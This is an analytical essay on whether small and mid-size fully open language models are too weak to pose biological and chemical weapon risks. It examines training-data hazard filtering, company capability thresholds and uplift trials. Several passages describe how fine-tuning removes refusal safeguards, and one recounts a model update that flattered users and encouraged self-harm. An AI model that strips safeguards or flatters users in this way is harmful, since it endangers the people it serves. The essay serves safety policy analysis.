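# Whether small and mid-size fully open language models stay below hazardous capability thresholds

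## Fully open models and the filtering of weapons-related text

A fully open language model is one whose developers publish the finished model, the training text, the code, and usually a series of snapshots saved during training. Research groups and companies release such models mainly so that outsiders can study how language models learn and build on the work. Much of the training text comes from the public web and some from scientific papers, and a fraction of those papers cover subjects that would interest someone trying to make a biological or chemical weapon.

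A lab that releases a fully open language model publishes its training text along with the model. That text may include papers on dual-use virology, which is research that helps people develop vaccines and track outbreaks but could also help someone make a virus more dangerous. The lab could remove these papers before training. One argument against doing so, the size argument, is that a model with 7 billion or 32 billion parameters is too weak to help anyone build a weapon, whatever its training data contained. Judging this argument requires knowing how training text gives a model its capabilities and how late a developer can still intervene.

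### How text gets into a model

A language model is a neural network that stores what it has learned as a long list of numbers, called weights or parameters. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific assessment by more than 100 independent experts, describes each weight as the strength of a connection between two nodes in the network. A "7B" model has seven billion parameters. A model with more parameters can store more facts and patterns, but is more expensive to train and run. *SmolLM2* (Ben Allal, Lozhkov and colleagues, 2025) defines "small" models as those with up to about 3 billion parameters. Models from there up to about 32 billion are mid-size. None of these needs a data centre to run. According to Ai2's *Olmo 3* (2025), the announcement of a 7B and a 32B model, the family runs on hardware ranging from laptops to research clusters.

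Developers measure text in tokens, which are short words or pieces of longer ones. In pretraining, the first and by far the longest stage, the model predicts the next token of a passage, over and over, and the training algorithm adjusts the weights a little to reduce the errors. Over billions or trillions of tokens the model picks up the structure of language and, as Ben Allal and colleagues note, a store of factual knowledge. The product is a base model, which simply continues whatever text a user gives it. If the corpus held a few thousand virology papers, this is the point at which their content could find its way into the weights. (How much of it a small model retains is another matter.)

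Mid-training comes next and is much shorter. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) call this stage annealing in *Deep Ignorance*, a study of the effects of removing biological-threat text from training data, and it took up one eleventh of the tokens in their own runs. The developers reset the learning rate, which governs how far each adjustment moves the weights, and give extra weight to high-quality and specialist text. Hugging Face's *SmolLM3* (2025) instead reserves "mid-training" for later work on long documents and step-by-step reasoning, and places the extra maths and code in a final "decay phase" of pretraining. Under either name, specialist text appears again in a higher proportion late in the process, so a filter that covered only the main pretraining corpus would miss any weapons-related text added at this stage.

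Post-training then turns the base model into a model people can talk to. Instruction tuning trains it on pairs of requests and good responses, and preference learning trains it to favour helpful responses over unhelpful ones. Many developers add reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for correct answers in fields like mathematics where a program can check them. During post-training, developers also teach the model to refuse dangerous requests.

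The order of these stages matters for the lab in the example. By the time it is ready to publish, its model has already been trained on the virology papers, and the only sure way to remove their influence is to train again without them. In *Olmo 3*, the technical report on the same family, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) count about 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 GPUs from the start of training to the evaluation of their 32B reasoning model, or $2.75 million at $2 per GPU-hour. Few non-profit labs would pay that twice because of doubts that arose after training. So in practice, a lab that relies on the size argument has to decide what to leave in the corpus based on a forecast of the model's capabilities, before it has a model to test.

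### Fully open and open-weight

Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, such as Alibaba's Qwen 3 or Google's Gemma 3, but its developer may keep the training data secret. Ettinger and colleagues define a fully open release as one that also includes the data and intermediate checkpoints (snapshots of the model) from each stage of training. Ai2 argues on its *OLMo 2* page that open weights alone do not make a model truly open, because researchers need the data and code as well.

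Fully open models can be large. In September 2026 Reuters, in *Abu Dhabi AI institute releases fully open-source models with training data, code*, reported on the release of K2 Horizon, whose largest model has 375 billion parameters. The size argument can apply only to projects whose models stay well below that size.

Full openness makes hazard filtering easier to check but can also make it easier to undo. Outsiders can search a fully open project's corpus for virology papers, whereas with open-weight models they mostly have to take the developer's word. EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a blog post that accompanies the paper of the same name, notes that some developers report filtering for safety, but that none had described the method, the amount of text removed, or the effect on the model. However, a fully open project also releases any hazardous text in its data along with the weights.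 Ettinger and colleagues published both the exact mix that trained Olmo 3 and the larger pool of cleaned text behind it. If a project filtered its mix but published an unfiltered pool, anyone could still download the removed papers. The papers were presumably already public, so this probably adds little for a would-be attacker who only wants to read them, but it would save one who wants to train them back into the model the work of collecting them.

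### Pythia, SmolLM and OLMo

*Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) describes 16 models built for scientific research by a collaboration led by EleutherAI, a non-profit research group. The models come in eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. Half trained on the Pile, a freely available collection of English-language datasets of roughly 300 billion tokens, and half on a copy without near-duplicates. Within each half, all models processed the same data in the same order, and the team prioritized consistency across sizes over the best performance for each model. The team published 154 checkpoints of each model so that researchers can study when in training, and at what size, an ability appears. EleutherAI also worked on the later filtering experiment in *Deep Ignorance*, whose models share the architecture of the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model.

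Hugging Face, a company that runs a large public repository of AI models, develops SmolLM for a more practical purpose, which is to provide capable models that run efficiently on modest devices such as phones. The second generation comes in sizes of 135 million, 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters, and the third, released in July 2025, has 3 billion. Hugging Face trained the first SmolLM on educational web pages (a dataset called FineWeb-Edu), educational Python code, and synthetic textbooks, blog posts and stories written by another language model. SmolLM3's pretraining data was 85 percent web text, 12 percent code and 3 percent mathematics at the start, and the web share had fallen to 63 percent by the end.

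OLMo (spelled Olmo in newer releases) is a project of the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit. Ai2 says its open releases let researchers understand and test how AI systems are made, not just use them. OLMo 2 ranges from 1 billion to 32 billion parameters and Olmo 3 comes at 7 and 32 billion, so the argument from small size is weakest for this project. Its training corpus is called Dolma. The third version, Dolma 3, is mostly the kind of material other open projects use, but it also includes a large collection of academic PDFs converted to plain text. Biological hazard filters look for certain academic papers, so this collection is an obvious place to apply one.

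Ai2 also returned to small models in November 2026, releasing a suite of five base models with 275 million to 2.7 billion parameters. Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro* (2026) presents the suite as Pythia's approach applied to a newer generation of models. According to the post, Pythia's largest model scores around chance on MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, while even the smallest Olmicro answers multiple-choice questions well above chance. The tests are not matched, so the comparison is loose. Still, a 12-billion-parameter model from 2023 and one from 2026 could differ greatly in capability, so a claim that models of a given size are too small to be dangerous needs to specify when those models were released.

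### What a hazard filter removes, and what other filters leave in

Hazard filtering means removing text that could help with biological, chemical or similar weapons before a model trains on it. To build their filter, O'Brien and colleagues started with 24,453 documents, largely scientific papers, from the makers of the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP), a public multiple-choice test of knowledge related to such weapons. They used a language model to extract key terms from these documents, which gave a blocklist of roughly 6,000 terms. They then ran a plain text search for these terms through the whole training corpus. More than 90 percent of the corpus documents contained fewer than two blocked terms and stayed in without further review.

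The remaining documents went to a classifier, a small model that the team had trained on labelled examples to distinguish worrying biology text from ordinary biology text. The team removed documents that scored above a set threshold. The classifier was needed because the blocklist also catches a lot of harmless medical writing that mentions pathogens. A stricter variant skipped the classifier and removed everything the blocklist caught, which was 8.42 percent of the pretraining documents and 9.36 percent of the annealing documents. Much of that text was certainly benign.

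Such a filter targets what EleutherAI calls proxy knowledge rather than weapon recipes. EleutherAI describes this knowledge as harmless in itself but close to the knowledge that a weapon-maker would need first. For instance, one WMDP category covers dual-use virology and includes a question about mutations that researchers observed when a bird flu virus spread through the air between mammals. People can have good reasons to want the answer, so removing such text has drawbacks as well as benefits.

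Developers who call a dataset "filtered" usually mean that they removed something other than weapons-related text. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists several aims of data curation, including reducing harmful content, duplicates and privacy violations, and treats removing dangerous knowledge as a separate aim. A toxicity filter that looks for abuse and slurs would miss the methods section of a virology paper, which contains neither. A privacy filter would remove personal details from the paper but leave the laboratory technique.

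Quality filters may even select for weapons-related text. FineWeb-Edu consists of web pages that a classifier judged educational, and the classifier was trained on a large language model's ratings of pages for educational value. A clear review article on how viruses adapt to new hosts should score very well. A corpus could pass through every one of these filters with its virology intact, and perhaps with a higher proportion of it than before.

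Unlike hazard filtering, refusal training leaves the corpus unchanged. The developer instead trains the finished model to decline requests for help with weapons. Any relevant facts the model learned in pretraining remain in the weights, even when it declines to state them. A filtered model may comply with such a request but provide no useful information.

### Why the choice weighs more for open weights

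A company that serves its model only through its own website or programming interface can tolerate some hazardous knowledge in the weights because it controls how people use them. It can screen requests and answers, watch for suspicious accounts, and repair a weakness for all users at once. A company that publishes the weights loses this control. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) notes that nobody can roll back all the existing copies of a published model or make sure that they receive safety updates. If a lab finds out a year later that its 32B model was more useful to a weapon-maker than it had assumed, it can do little more than take down its own download page.

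Refusals are a poor substitute for filtering, because anyone with the weights can fine-tune the model, or continue its training on a small amount of new text. In the earlier studies that O'Brien and colleagues review, at most a few hundred steps of fine-tuning consistently undid the safeguards that developers had added after pretraining. Fine-tuning can do this even without hazardous text. EleutherAI reports that Wikipedia text was enough to break the post-training defences in its comparison, including circuit breaking, which trains a model to scramble its own internal processing of harmful text.

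Getting a model that doesn't refuse is even easier with fully open projects, because they publish their base models. Pythia and Olmicro consist only of base models, and Hugging Face and Ai2 release base versions alongside their chat versions. A base model has had no refusal training, so there are no refusals to remove. A fully open project that wants to build protection into the weights therefore more or less has to do it through the training data.

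Knowledge that a model never acquired is harder to put back, because an attacker has to gather the material and train on it. Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, call the curation and filtering of training data "currently the safeguard hardest to strip out after release". Casper also co-led the *Deep Ignorance* study, so this is not fully independent support for its findings, although the document had more than 100 contributors. Even a safeguard that nobody can remove is worth little if it blocks a capability the model would not have had anyway, and a defender of the size argument would say this is true of a 7B model.

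That reply covers only the model, but a fully open project also releases its training corpus. Biderman and colleagues list other models that used the Pile, including Megatron-Turing NLG, which has 530 billion parameters, more than forty times as many as the largest Pythia model. Later users can filter out hazardous text themselves. But if they use the corpus unfiltered, the original project's reason for leaving the virology text in, that its own model was small, does not apply to their model.

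## What the Pythia, SmolLM and OLMo projects say about hazardous content

The papers that introduced Pythia and OLMo don't show that their developers left virology papers in the training data because they judged the models too weak to use them. The Pythia team doesn't discuss weapons-related text in the main part of its paper, and Ai2 defends the OLMo release in its 2024 ethics statement on grounds unrelated to model size. The clearest published version of the argument that small models are too weak to use such material comes from another project, a 2026 corpus called SYNTH. Anyone testing the argument therefore has to reconstruct much of it and distinguish what a team wrote from what a reader might infer.

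### Pythia and the Pile

Pythia was trained on the Pile. *GPT-NeoX-20B* (Black, Biderman and colleagues, 2022), an earlier EleutherAI paper about a 20-billion-parameter model, lists the Pile's 22 sources. Two of them, PubMed Abstracts and PubMed Central, are large collections of biomedical research that almost certainly include some of the dual-use virology a hazard filter targets.

Biderman and colleagues give three reasons for training Pythia on the Pile. It is free and public, models trained on it had scored higher than models trained on the web-crawl datasets C4 and OSCAR, and many leading models had already used it. These reasons apply to the corpus as a whole. The paper's main text describes no step that removed weapons-related text and gives no reason for leaving it in.

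The Pythia team may have left virology text in the Pile because removing it would have made the suite a less standard baseline for later research. The team cites the aim of providing a baseline when it explains that it kept to English to stay close to common practice. It also says that it was confident it knew broadly what the Pile contained and didn't feel qualified to vet the multilingual alternatives, so the contents of the corpus did matter to the choice. But the team never applies either consideration to hazardous text, and it may not have thought about it.

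The Pythia paper examined how particular training text affects a model. At four sizes between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters, the researchers went back to a checkpoint near the end of training and repeated the last 7 percent of the run with masculine pronouns changed to feminine ones. On a test of gender stereotypes about occupations, bias fell at every size, and the largest model ended up with the opposite bias. A late, partial edit to the training data could therefore change the finished model's behaviour with little loss of general language ability.

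In another experiment, closer to the question of hazardous content, the researchers tested whether a developer could keep a model from memorizing unwanted passages by choosing when the model sees them. They counted a passage as memorized if the model, given 32 tokens of it, reproduced the next 32 exactly. The 12-billion-parameter model memorized passages at about the same rate throughout training, although the researchers had expected it to memorize more of what it saw late. Moving unwanted text to the start or the end of the run therefore doesn't help. They advise developers who are especially worried about certain passages to put them at the start, because memorization may then show up in a half-trained model, while there is still time to react.

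The concern here was word-for-word repetition, but someone trying to build a weapon needs facts and methods, which a model can learn without memorizing any passage. Still, if the order of the training data makes no difference, a developer who wants to keep something out of the weights has little choice but to remove it from the data.

### EleutherAI's case for release, and its later view

EleutherAI set out its position on misuse a year before Pythia, when Black and colleagues published GPT-NeoX-20B in April 2022. To their knowledge, it was the largest dense language model with public weights. (A dense model uses every parameter to process every token.) They expected objections and answered them in the paper.

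Their answer has little in common with the size argument, because they treat the model's size as a reason to release it. They write that many of the most interesting capabilities appear only above a certain number of parameters, so researchers can't study them in smaller models. They wanted people outside a few large companies to have a model big enough for work on safety and on how models work internally.

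Black and colleagues also argue that keeping weights private is not enough to prevent misuse and mainly obstructs outside researchers. They write that the companies and governments that can afford to train such models are "overwhelmingly more likely to do large scale harm" than a random individual. That may well be true, but a public release reaches everyone, so for biological weapons the relevant person is the rare one who wants to cause mass harm and lacks only the knowledge. The danger they name in this part of their discussion is instead that the release might speed up research on more capable AI.

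They write that their case "hinges crucially on the particular circumstances of this release", so it does not automatically apply to a later, stronger model.

They report using the Pile as it was because they lacked the resources to compare different versions of the corpus at full scale and had seen no noticeable effect at smaller scales. This passage is about duplicate documents. The same lack of resources would also push a small organisation to accept a corpus without testing a hazard filter, but the paper doesn't make that connection.

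By 2025 EleutherAI had changed its mind about training data. In its *Deep Ignorance* blog post, it said that removing concerning data should be the first step. Kyle O'Brien, the study's lead author, had also been an author of the Pythia paper. EleutherAI still believed in publishing weights and continued to publish them. Its 2022 argument that withholding a model is a poor way to prevent misuse is compatible with filtering the corpus.

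### SmolLM and OLMo

Hugging Face selected SmolLM's web text for its educational value. That choice doesn't show whether anyone there considered the hazards of including a clear page about virology, or whether the team relied on the argument that small models stay below hazardous capability thresholds. The argument would suit SmolLM better than most projects because its largest model has 3 billion parameters, but that doesn't show that the team relied on it either.

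Ai2 has been more explicit. *Accelerating the Science of Language Models* (Groeneveld, Beltagy and colleagues, 2024) introduced the first OLMo models, with 1 and 7 billion parameters, and described how Ai2 built the Dolma corpus. The pipeline filters documents by language, quality and content, then removes duplicates and mixes the sources. One source is Semantic Scholar, a search engine for research. Its 38.8 million academic papers make up about 57 billion of Dolma's 2.7 trillion tokens, or roughly 2 percent.

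The OLMo paper mentions "content filtering" but leaves the details to a separate report on Dolma. Its discussion of limitations lists toxic language, personal information and copyrighted text as problematic content. It says the team reduced these as well as it could, and that no available method removes them completely. The paper doesn't mention weapons-related text or give a reason for keeping it.

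To get a fair result on Paloma, a test of how well a model predicts text from 585 different domains, the team also deleted every training document that contained paragraphs from the test. A hazard filter is harder to build, because dangerous virology is harder to recognise than copied paragraphs, but the deletion shows that in 2024 Ai2 could already search a corpus of trillions of tokens for specified content and remove it.

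In the OLMo paper's ethics statement, Groeneveld and colleagues accept that people may use the models in unintended ways that cause harm. They argue that a stricter licence for OLMo wouldn't remove the overall risk in the field, because other teams had released a number of comparable models with very permissive licences over the previous year.

This is a stated reason for a choice of licence. It becomes a reason for leaving virology papers in the corpus only if one adds that removing hazardous knowledge from OLMo protects nobody when comparable models already contain it, a step that is at most implied. Even then, the argument, if it holds, depends on what others have already released rather than on size. It would apply equally to a 70-billion-parameter model if others had already released a similar one, and it would fail for a small model that was the first of its kind. It would not have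 worked in this simple form for GPT-NeoX-20B, because there was no other public dense model of that size.

The size argument gets weaker as Ai2 moves from 7 to 32 billion parameters, and it fails if a 32B model is no longer weak. This growth doesn't weaken the argument from existing models, as long as other developers keep releasing models at least as strong.

Groeneveld and colleagues also say in the same statement that openness will speed up research on understanding and reducing the harms. This is plausible, because outsiders can't trace a capability to its source without seeing the training data. But it is mostly an argument for publishing the corpus, and a filtered corpus can be just as public. Only research on the hazardous text itself, such as how much of it a model retains, requires the text to be in the corpus. That research would ideally compare a model trained with the text to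 one trained without it, and a single unfiltered release provides only the first.

In their discussion of limitations, they write that "The data that models are trained on is what gives models their capabilities". If so, a model's parameter count alone can't establish what it can do, which weakens any argument based on size.

### The SYNTH statement

*It's All Training* (2026) contains the size argument. In it, a team from the company PleIAs and several European universities presents SYNTH, a corpus of almost 80 billion tokens that language models generated from 58,698 Wikipedia articles. The team trained four models on the corpus. The corpus and weights are intended for public release but the training code isn't, so the models are not quite fully open.

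The argument appears in the checklist that the NeurIPS conference requires authors to fill in. The team writes that it doesn't discuss negative effects on society in detail because the models are small, with at most 1.05 billion active parameters, and limited compared with frontier systems, and because the data comes from openly licensed encyclopedias. It answers that the question about safeguards for releases with a high risk of misuse doesn't apply, and gives the same two reasons for seeing "limited dual-use risk". Checklist answers tend to be brief, so it would be unfair to treat these two as a worked-out theory, but they clearly state a view that other projects leave unsaid.

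The largest SYNTH model is mid-size by total parameters, with 13.2 billion, more than the largest Pythia model. Only about 1 billion are active for any given token, because the model is a mixture of experts, a design in which each token passes through only part of the network (here, one of 16 "experts" in each layer). The active count is a good guide to how much computation the model needs but a worse guide to how much it knows, because facts can sit in any of the experts. On questions about 500 Wikipedia subjects, 46 percent of the large model's claims matched the articles, against 42 percent for the dense SYNTH model with 594 million parameters, even though the large model had trained on about a third as many tokens.

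The other half of the statement, about encyclopedic sources, has better support in the team's own results. They questioned the large model about 600 more Wikipedia subjects that were not among its source articles. It declined to answer for 67 percent of them, compared with 20 percent for subjects from its sources, and when it did answer, its precision fell from 82 to 62 percent. OLMoE, an Ai2 model trained on web text, declined only 7 percent of the same 600 subjects and kept a precision of 81 percent. The difference most likely comes from the training data rather than model size, because OLMoE has a similar number of active parameters and fewer in total (7 billion).

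The SYNTH team has the beginnings of an argument for controlling the training data. It chose a narrow set of sources, and its models know little outside them. An encyclopedia covers dangerous pathogens and poisons, but it usually leaves out the laboratory detail that a hazard filter is meant to catch. A project that trains on tens of millions of academic papers can make the same remark about size, but not the same argument about its sources.

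The team also cites automated ratings that place SYNTH among the safest open corpora. Those ratings cover only the documents and don't measure whether the finished models would help someone build or acquire a weapon.

### The size argument, premise by premise

Put together from these fragments, and filled in where the projects leave gaps, the size argument runs as follows:

1. A model is dangerous only if its capabilities exceed some threshold.
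2. Models of this size are below the threshold.
3. They stay below it when other people fine-tune them or connect them to tools.
4. The project's next model will also be below it, or the project will notice in time that it isn't.

Therefore, filtering now gains nothing worth its cost.

Premise 1 rules out the possibility that a model's help to a weapon-maker grows gradually, saving him a week here and a failed experiment there. If it does grow that way, no level of capability is entirely safe, and a weaker model merely does less harm. Neither the OLMo team nor the SYNTH team says where a threshold might lie. The SYNTH team compares its models with frontier systems, which keep improving. A project whose models always trail the best ones by the same distance will also get stronger every year, and could eventually cross a fixed threshold.

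The most useful evidence for premise 2 comes from Pythia, although nobody collected it for this purpose. Biderman and colleagues tested whether models answer trivia questions better when the relevant names occur more often in the training data. In models with 2.8 billion parameters or more, a clear link emerged about 45 percent of the way through training. The link was largely absent in smaller models. Models below 1 billion parameters did badly on such tasks however often the relevant material appeared, even when given up to 16 worked examples. This suggests that a very small model would retain little from a few thousand virology papers scattered through a huge corpus.

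That is real but indirect support, and it applies only to models below around 3 billion parameters. Three of Pythia's eight sizes are in the range where models start to retain repeated material, and so are the 7B and 32B OLMo models. Biderman and colleagues suggest that developers who care whether a model will know a fact should count how often it occurs in the data and use the count to predict recall at a given size. A fully open project could do this for the key terms of dual-use virology. It would be an easy first test of premise 2, and much better than pointing to the parameter count.

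These papers don't defend premise 3, and several of their results, all in harmless subjects, count against it. The base 7B OLMo model scored 28 percent on the MMLU knowledge test, where guessing gives 25, and 47 percent after instruction tuning. Much of the gain may come from learning how to answer multiple-choice questions, since the facts were presumably in the weights already. That still weakens the size argument, because a base model can score low despite having knowledge that ordinary fine-tuning brings out. Prompting alone can have a similar effect. Five worked examples in the prompt raised GPT-NeoX-20B's average score by about 6 points, but that of FairSeq 13B, another public model, by less than 2.

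The SYNTH team taught its 594-million-parameter model a specialist subject by fine-tuning it on telecommunications text. The team started with about 93 million tokens, mostly from technical standards, and used its pipeline to expand them to about 460 million. Accuracy on a telecommunications test rose from 42 to 57 percent. In a separate experiment, the team taught the same model to call external software tools, which the base version never did, and its score on a tool-use test rose from 28 to 53 percent. These scores are modest, and radio standards are easier to learn from than the craft knowledge of a virology lab, much of which nobody writes down. Still, according to premise 3, adding specialist knowledge and tools won't matter, but here each raised the score of a model far smaller than any mid-size OLMo.

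Premise 4 is a forecast, and OLMo's early history shows how quickly such a forecast can go out of date. In the same 2024 paper, Groeneveld and colleagues report that they had raised the MMLU score by 24 points since the original release, to 52 percent, by improving the data and training setup. They did not use a larger model, so a project that tracked only parameter counts would have missed the improvement.

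The second half of the premise, that the project will notice in time, is more promising. A project that saves checkpoints can test them during the run and stop if a hazardous capability appears. But in Pythia's trivia result, the link between repeated text and correct answers was missing from checkpoints before the 45 percent mark, so a single early test would have been falsely reassuring. The project would need to test throughout the run and again after fine-tuning, and decide beforehand which result would make it stop. Neither the Pythia paper nor the 2024 OLMo paper describes such a plan for weapons-related capabilities.

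The conclusion depends on a claim about cost as well as the four premises. If a filter cost almost nothing, even a small chance that premise 3 or 4 is false would justify using one. These papers come closest to a cost argument when Black and colleagues say they couldn't afford to compare versions of the Pile, but that remark is from 2022 and concerns duplicates. Neither the OLMo nor the SYNTH team estimates what a hazard filter would cost. EleutherAI, which had trained on the unfiltered Pile for years, later measured that cost in the *Deep Ignorance* experiment.

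## What counts as a hazardous capability in an open model

Premise 1 of the size argument needs a threshold. Three of the largest commercial AI developers have published thresholds because their safety policies tie safeguards to them. Each threshold describes how much a model would help a certain kind of person make or use a weapon, and none refers to a number of parameters. The amount of help is much harder to establish than a parameter count. For an open model, the assessment must also cover anything others could do to the model after its release.

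### The thresholds in three safety frameworks

The definitions come from OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). OpenAI's framework dates from April 2025, but in May 2026 the company still called it the foundation of how it manages the most serious risks (OpenAI, 2026). Each company sets a lower and a higher level. OpenAI's and Anthropic's levels cover biological and chemical weapons, and Google's also cover radiological and nuclear ones.

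| Developer and level | Who gets the help | What the help makes possible | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | "Novices", meaning anyone with a basic relevant technical background | Creating known biological or chemical threats | The tools available in 2021 |
| OpenAI, Critical | An expert, or nobody if the model can do the work itself | Developing a highly dangerous new threat, or producing a biological threat from start to finish without human intervention | No baseline given |
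| Anthropic, non-novel weapons | People with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree | Making or obtaining, and then using, weapons that could cause catastrophic damage | No baseline given |
| Anthropic, novel weapons | A well-funded team that includes recent PhDs | Developing new weapons, with effects like those of COVID-19 or worse, without one of the few leading specialists | For example, the best AI models of 2023 |
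| Google, tracked level | Actors with low to medium resources | Attacks that could cause significant but not severe harm | A world without generative AI |
| Google, critical level | Actors with low to medium resources | Additional expected harm on a severe scale | A world without generative AI |

Size plays a minor part in Google's process. Google looks at characteristics such as size and general benchmark results to decide whether a new version of a model has changed enough to need a full assessment. It may run the same check on models that are not at the frontier. A fully open project could also use size to decide which models to test more thoroughly. Laws that use training compute to decide which developers have duties also sort models by scale.

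The companies use test scores as warnings. For each automated test, OpenAI decides in advance which score would suggest that a model may have reached a threshold. A group of company leaders then weighs the scores alongside other evidence, which can include outside experts' assessments and laboratory studies. Google sets "alert thresholds" for a similar purpose and admits that its assessments often involve some subjective analysis. Anthropic writes that it can't yet say in much detail which evaluations it will use to determine whether a model has passed a threshold. There is therefore no published score that Ai2 could use to determine whether a 7B model has reached a threshold.

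The last column of the table matters a great deal for open models. OpenAI and Google compare the model's help with what people could do before such models existed, so their thresholds don't rise as other models improve. By these definitions, a 32B model could have a hazardous capability even if an attacker could get the same help from a dozen other downloadable models. OpenAI and Google take those other models into account later, when they decide how strong their safeguards need to be. Measuring uplift against today's web search, which includes AI-written answers, would give a smaller number for the same model.

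Premise 1 (that a model is dangerous only above some threshold) is doubtful as a description of how models work. OpenAI's thresholds concern severe harm, which it defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or economic damage of hundreds of billions of dollars. A model that helped with a much smaller attack could stay below OpenAI's High threshold. Google introduced its tracked level in April 2026 to capture significant risks that may appear below its critical level. High is also somewhat vague about how many people a model has to help. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an online commentary, points out that High could mean enabling 0.01 percent of novices or all of them.

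The premise makes more sense as a rule for deciding when safeguards are worthwhile. Google uses it this way and accepts the risk of any model that reaches none of its levels. A fully open project could adopt such a rule, but it would have to name the level, because a model might be above Google's tracked level and below OpenAI's High. It would also have to give a date, because thresholds change. Anthropic (2026) added a threshold for help to moderately resourced state weapons programmes in March 2025 and reworded its threshold for novel weapons in May 2026.

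### Where the strongest models stand

Frontier developers already act as though their best models have reached the lower level. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI treated ChatGPT Agent, released in July 2025, as High in biology and chemistry, though it had judged o3, from earlier that year, to be below High. *CB Threat Models*, an unofficial summary of Anthropic's threat models, states that Claude Mythos Preview has probably crossed the threshold for non-novel weapons (CB-1). Anthropic's own policy supports this, since it commits the company to maintaining protections already in place for models with this ability.

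The threshold for novel weapons, CB-2, is far more demanding. A model that reached it could replace one of perhaps a few hundred specialists in the world. CB-2 is not relevant to 7B models for now, and the lower threshold is the relevant test for small and mid-size models.

A frontier model has reached the lower threshold, so the threshold is no longer hypothetical, and a project could measure the distance between that model and a 7B model. This doesn't mean that a 7B model is close to the threshold. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that the best open-weight models are only 6 to 12 months behind the frontier. Most of those models are much larger than anything Ai2 or Hugging Face has trained, so the lag for OLMo and SmolLM should be longer.

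### Knowing facts, guiding a task and changing the result

Suppose someone who has never baked bread asks a language model for help with a sourdough loaf. The model may correctly state that wild yeast and bacteria make the dough rise, and get full marks on a fermentation quiz. Most tests measure this kind of knowledge.

If a beginner's loaf comes out flat and dense, a useful reply would ask for missing details, such as how warm the kitchen was and what the dough looked like before baking. From the answers, the model would work out that the dough had needed longer to rise. A model that can do this can guide a task, but a quiz doesn't test whether it can identify what the beginner has left out.

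Even a model that gives excellent guidance may not help beginners bake bread. To test this, a researcher could give the model to fifty beginners, give fifty others a cookbook and web search, and count the edible loaves from each group. The difference is the uplift. It might be zero because the cookbook was good enough, or because most loaves failed through clumsy shaping that no written advice could fix. It might be negative if the model confidently gave bad advice, as weak models often do.

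All the thresholds in the table concern uplift, whereas a multiple-choice test such as WMDP is like the fermentation quiz. Some newer tests come closer to measuring guidance. For TroubleshootingBench, introduced by Wallace and colleagues, experts with PhDs wrote down laboratory procedures that they had used themselves and that weren't available online. They then put a mistake into one of the steps, described how the experiment turned out, and asked what had gone wrong. Twelve other experts answered a set of 52 questions to provide a human baseline. A model can't do well by recalling a web page, but the question still contains a complete and accurate account of the procedure and the failure, which a real beginner might be unable to supply.

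Low scores on knowledge tests are therefore more informative than high ones. A model that knows almost nothing about a hazardous subject is unlikely to help someone troubleshoot a failed attempt, unless the prompt includes good reference material, whereas a model with full marks may or may not help. Low scores can therefore support the size argument, which needs only evidence that small models can't help. A project could rule out many hazardous capabilities with cheap tests if it used a version of the model that doesn't refuse or withhold answers.

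### A laboratory trial with novices

Trials that directly measure uplift in biology are expensive and tend to have few participants. In February 2026, Hong and colleagues reported a randomised laboratory trial with 153 novices, some using language models from mid-2025 and the others only the internet. In the group with models, 5.2 percent completed a core sequence of laboratory tasks, compared with 6.6 percent in the internet-only group. If the groups were about the same size, those percentages represent four people and five people.

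With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. By a standard calculation, researchers would need roughly 300 people in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting even a doubling from 6.6 percent. Hong and colleagues also estimated that people with a model were about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a given task, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. That range includes both a quarter lower chance of success and a more than doubled one. The researchers did not plan this comparison in advance, so the post-hoc estimate deserves less weight than a planned result.

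The trial does support premise 2. Its models were presumably much stronger than any OLMo or SmolLM model available at the time. If those models didn't clearly help novices finish, a 7B model probably wouldn't have either, and it might have misled them more often.

How far this result generalizes depends on why most people failed, which the completion figures alone don't show. If the obstacle was manual skill, text from any model can give only limited help, and the result should hold for small models for years. If the novices didn't know what to ask or couldn't tell good advice from bad, a later model that generated better questions might help a great deal, and eventually a small model might too.

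The trial also covers only some of the people a developer should worry about. A trained biologist who can describe a problem precisely and spot a wrong answer might get more out of the same model than a novice. An average over 153 people is also a poor guide to the rare person who is unusually good at working with a model. If High means enabling one novice in a thousand, a trial of this size could not detect it.

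OpenAI was treating ChatGPT Agent as High in the same year that the trial's models date from. This is compatible with the trial's results, because OpenAI decides on the totality of its evidence and can act before anyone has shown that a model helps people do better in a laboratory. A model can therefore cross a developer's threshold without researchers having measured a large uplift from it. A defender of the size argument could fairly say that the thresholds are cautious, but caution is easier to justify for an open model because its developer can't tighten the rules after release.

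### Why other people's changes count

Premise 3 is that a small model stays below the threshold even when other people fine-tune it or connect it to tools. Casper and colleagues report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards. They write that enough fine-tuning on enough data can disable any model's safeguards, so developers can at most make the work burdensome.

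They also give an example of why mistakes are harder to correct in open-weight models. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then restored the previous version after outside testers found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. It could not do the same with its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which had more than 3 million downloads a month at the time of their paper.

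Under OpenAI's framework, a decision to release a model's weights can by itself require a new assessment, even if the company has already assessed the model for use on its own servers. Testers are supposed to use a version that almost never refuses, give it the best tools available, and fine-tune it if the weights will be public. Even then, OpenAI regards the result as a lower bound on what the model could do, because methods of eliciting a model's capabilities keep improving.

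People will be able to apply the fine-tuning methods and tools of 2028 to weights that Ai2 publishes in 2026. The argument that a model is too small to be hazardous therefore has to hold for later uses too, and a test on the day of release needs to leave some margin below the threshold.

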